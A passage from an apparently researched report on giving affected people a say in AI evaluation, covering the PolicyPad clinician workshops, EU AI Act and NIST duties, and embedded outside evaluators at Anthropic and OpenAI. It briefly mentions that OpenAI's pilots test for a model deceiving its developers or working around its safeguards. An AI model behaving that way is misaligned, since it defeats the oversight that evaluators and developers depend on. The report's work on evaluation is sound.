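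The survey covered many kinds of AI systems, and 99 of the respondents came from Prolific, so it is weak evidence about the few companies that build the largest assistants. The interviewees had volunteered and seemed to care about participation more than most, so practice elsewhere may be worse than they described. However, people who care about an issue may also remember more of the arguments they lost, which could make their accounts too negative.

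### Letting outsiders write the policy

A finding that fits no category would fare better if affected people had helped write the categories. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied one such arrangement in *PolicyPad*, in which outside experts drafted rules for how a language model should behave. From January to April 2024, nine American mental health clinicians met online in 19 workshops that OpenAI organised with outside researchers. They sorted examples of what users might ask a model about their mental health. Then they proposed rules for the replies, merged similar rules and voted on them.

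The clinicians wanted to see quickly how a rule would change a model's replies, so the researchers built PolicyPad, a shared document in which a group drafts a policy while each member tests it in a private sidebar. One member might write that the model should suggest professional help, send a made-up user message to a model that follows the draft, and bring the reply back to the group if it sounds dismissive.

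In a trial with 22 experts in mental health or law, working in eight groups, PolicyPad led to more novel policies than a simpler set-up. The researchers judged novelty by how far the drafts departed from published rules, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The new material included more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert and on asking for essential facts early in a conversation. A developer would still have to decide whether to adopt the drafts.

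Experts needed at least two years of work with clients and an advanced degree, finished or in progress. Patients lack some of a psychologist's knowledge about crises, but they know what it is like to receive a reply that recommends a hotline for the fourth time. PolicyPad's design would allow patients to use it too. OpenAI and its partners also recruited and paid the clinicians, and either OpenAI or a collaborator set each agenda, so the clinicians had less influence over the subject than over the wording.

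### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on credit. An assistant that ranked regional graduates' applications would count as high-risk, while a companion chatbot usually would not. The US framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, and covers all kinds of AI.

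| Rule | Who is bound | From when | Must they consult affected people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9: risk management | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 for uses such as hiring; August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover | No |
| AI Act, Article 27: fundamental-rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | December 2027 | No, though the Act's preamble suggests it |
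| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Available since January 2023 | No, but it recommends doing so |

Both articles were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. Article 9 requires a provider to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system against measures chosen in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups, but it does not have to consult them.

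Before first using a system, an organisation covered by Article 27 of the EU AI Act must describe who the system could harm, how, and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs. The preamble says the organisation could involve representatives of the affected groups. Kallina and colleagues quote the Act's wording on promoting "stakeholders' participation" as an example of a general requirement, but the phrase comes from the chapter on voluntary codes of conduct.

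NIST's framework recommends that organisations collect feedback from outside the development team and give affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. It also recommends consulting those communities when assessing a system, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company with a high tolerance for risk can therefore follow the framework while consulting them very little.

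These rules still give a workshop some leverage. Once an organiser has sent a provider a clear description of a failure, the provider will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. That may also make a cautious legal department reluctant to hold the workshop.

### Outside evaluators with a desk inside

In autumn 2026 two developers gave some outsiders far more access than any workshop participant has had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, the safety laboratories Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

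The terms differ considerably. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on METR's team of six, gives the conditions at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication.

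| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Laptops, office space and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected evaluations for six weeks |
| Limits on publishing | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
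| If the company refuses something | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm what an employee said | Transluce can report refused requests and take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's scheme fell short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too far for it to reach an answer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded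 evaluators should see or how they should report.

None of the organisations that the two companies named represents an affected group. Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in assessing advanced models, which survivors of controlling relationships would rarely have. OpenAI's pilots test for different problems, such as a model deceiving its developers or working around its safeguards, so an evaluator could complete one without checking whether a chatbot repeats a confidence to the wrong person.

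Affected groups can publish freely about a product once it is on sale, as in the Korean study of commercial chatbots, but before release they would probably need permission. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) classify an unreleased model's outputs as confidential and require testers to submit any publication for approval. Participants who signed such a contract could not tell their own community what the chatbot had said.

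The published accounts of the workshops describe pay, consent and sometimes counselling, but mention no right for participants to an answer from the company. The closest thing to a right to publish was in Ocean View, where leaders of the local arts organisation co-wrote the paper. Participants would need to see how the company had worded their finding, what the tester found and what the company decided, but they would not need source code or an office.

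Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outside specialists to review how it had estimated the worst harm someone could do with them. It changed the procedure on their advice, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

### Advice or bargaining power

The Scandinavian unions did not depend on such goodwill. Employers needed union members to work with the new systems, so a union could make its demands part of an agreement. The AI Act gives workers less power. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but will not need their consent. National law can go further, as in Germany, where works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees. Users of a companion chatbot can only threaten to stop using it, and those who have grown attached to it may be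 unable to do so.

Critics argue that workshops without such power lend legitimacy to decisions management has already made. Kallina and colleagues' interviews support the claim that the decisions come first. One interviewee also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", which would make a consultation worse than useless for finding failures. The interviews do not show that holding a workshop makes the public trust a product more, so the claim about legitimacy remains a reasonable suspicion.

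Others would reply that advice changes products anyway, as when RadPlan gained an approval log at the cancer specialists' request. With gpt-oss, advice changed OpenAI's test for estimating the risk, not the product. The advisers in both cases had some standing, which the woman whose husband searched her phone lacks. OpenAI had invited the assessors for their technical judgement, and the specialists worked for the hospital group that had bought the tool.

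A company is probably most likely to follow advice when the remedy is cheap and somebody inside already wants it. It might add a passcode, for example. A finding that the chatbot should have no memory, or that the release should wait six months, threatens revenue and the plans of people who outrank whoever ran the workshop. Bargaining power matters most for findings like that, though it would not make participants right, since a union can also bargain for a bad design.

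A developer unwilling to share control could still promise, before the workshop, to answer every finding in writing by a set date, giving a reason and naming whoever accepted any remaining risk. Participants could then publish the findings and the answers. They would have to withhold some failures until the company had fixed them, because an account of how to question a sleeping woman's chatbot, for example, would help her husband do it. The agreement would therefore need a deadline after which participants could publish even if the company had done nothing.
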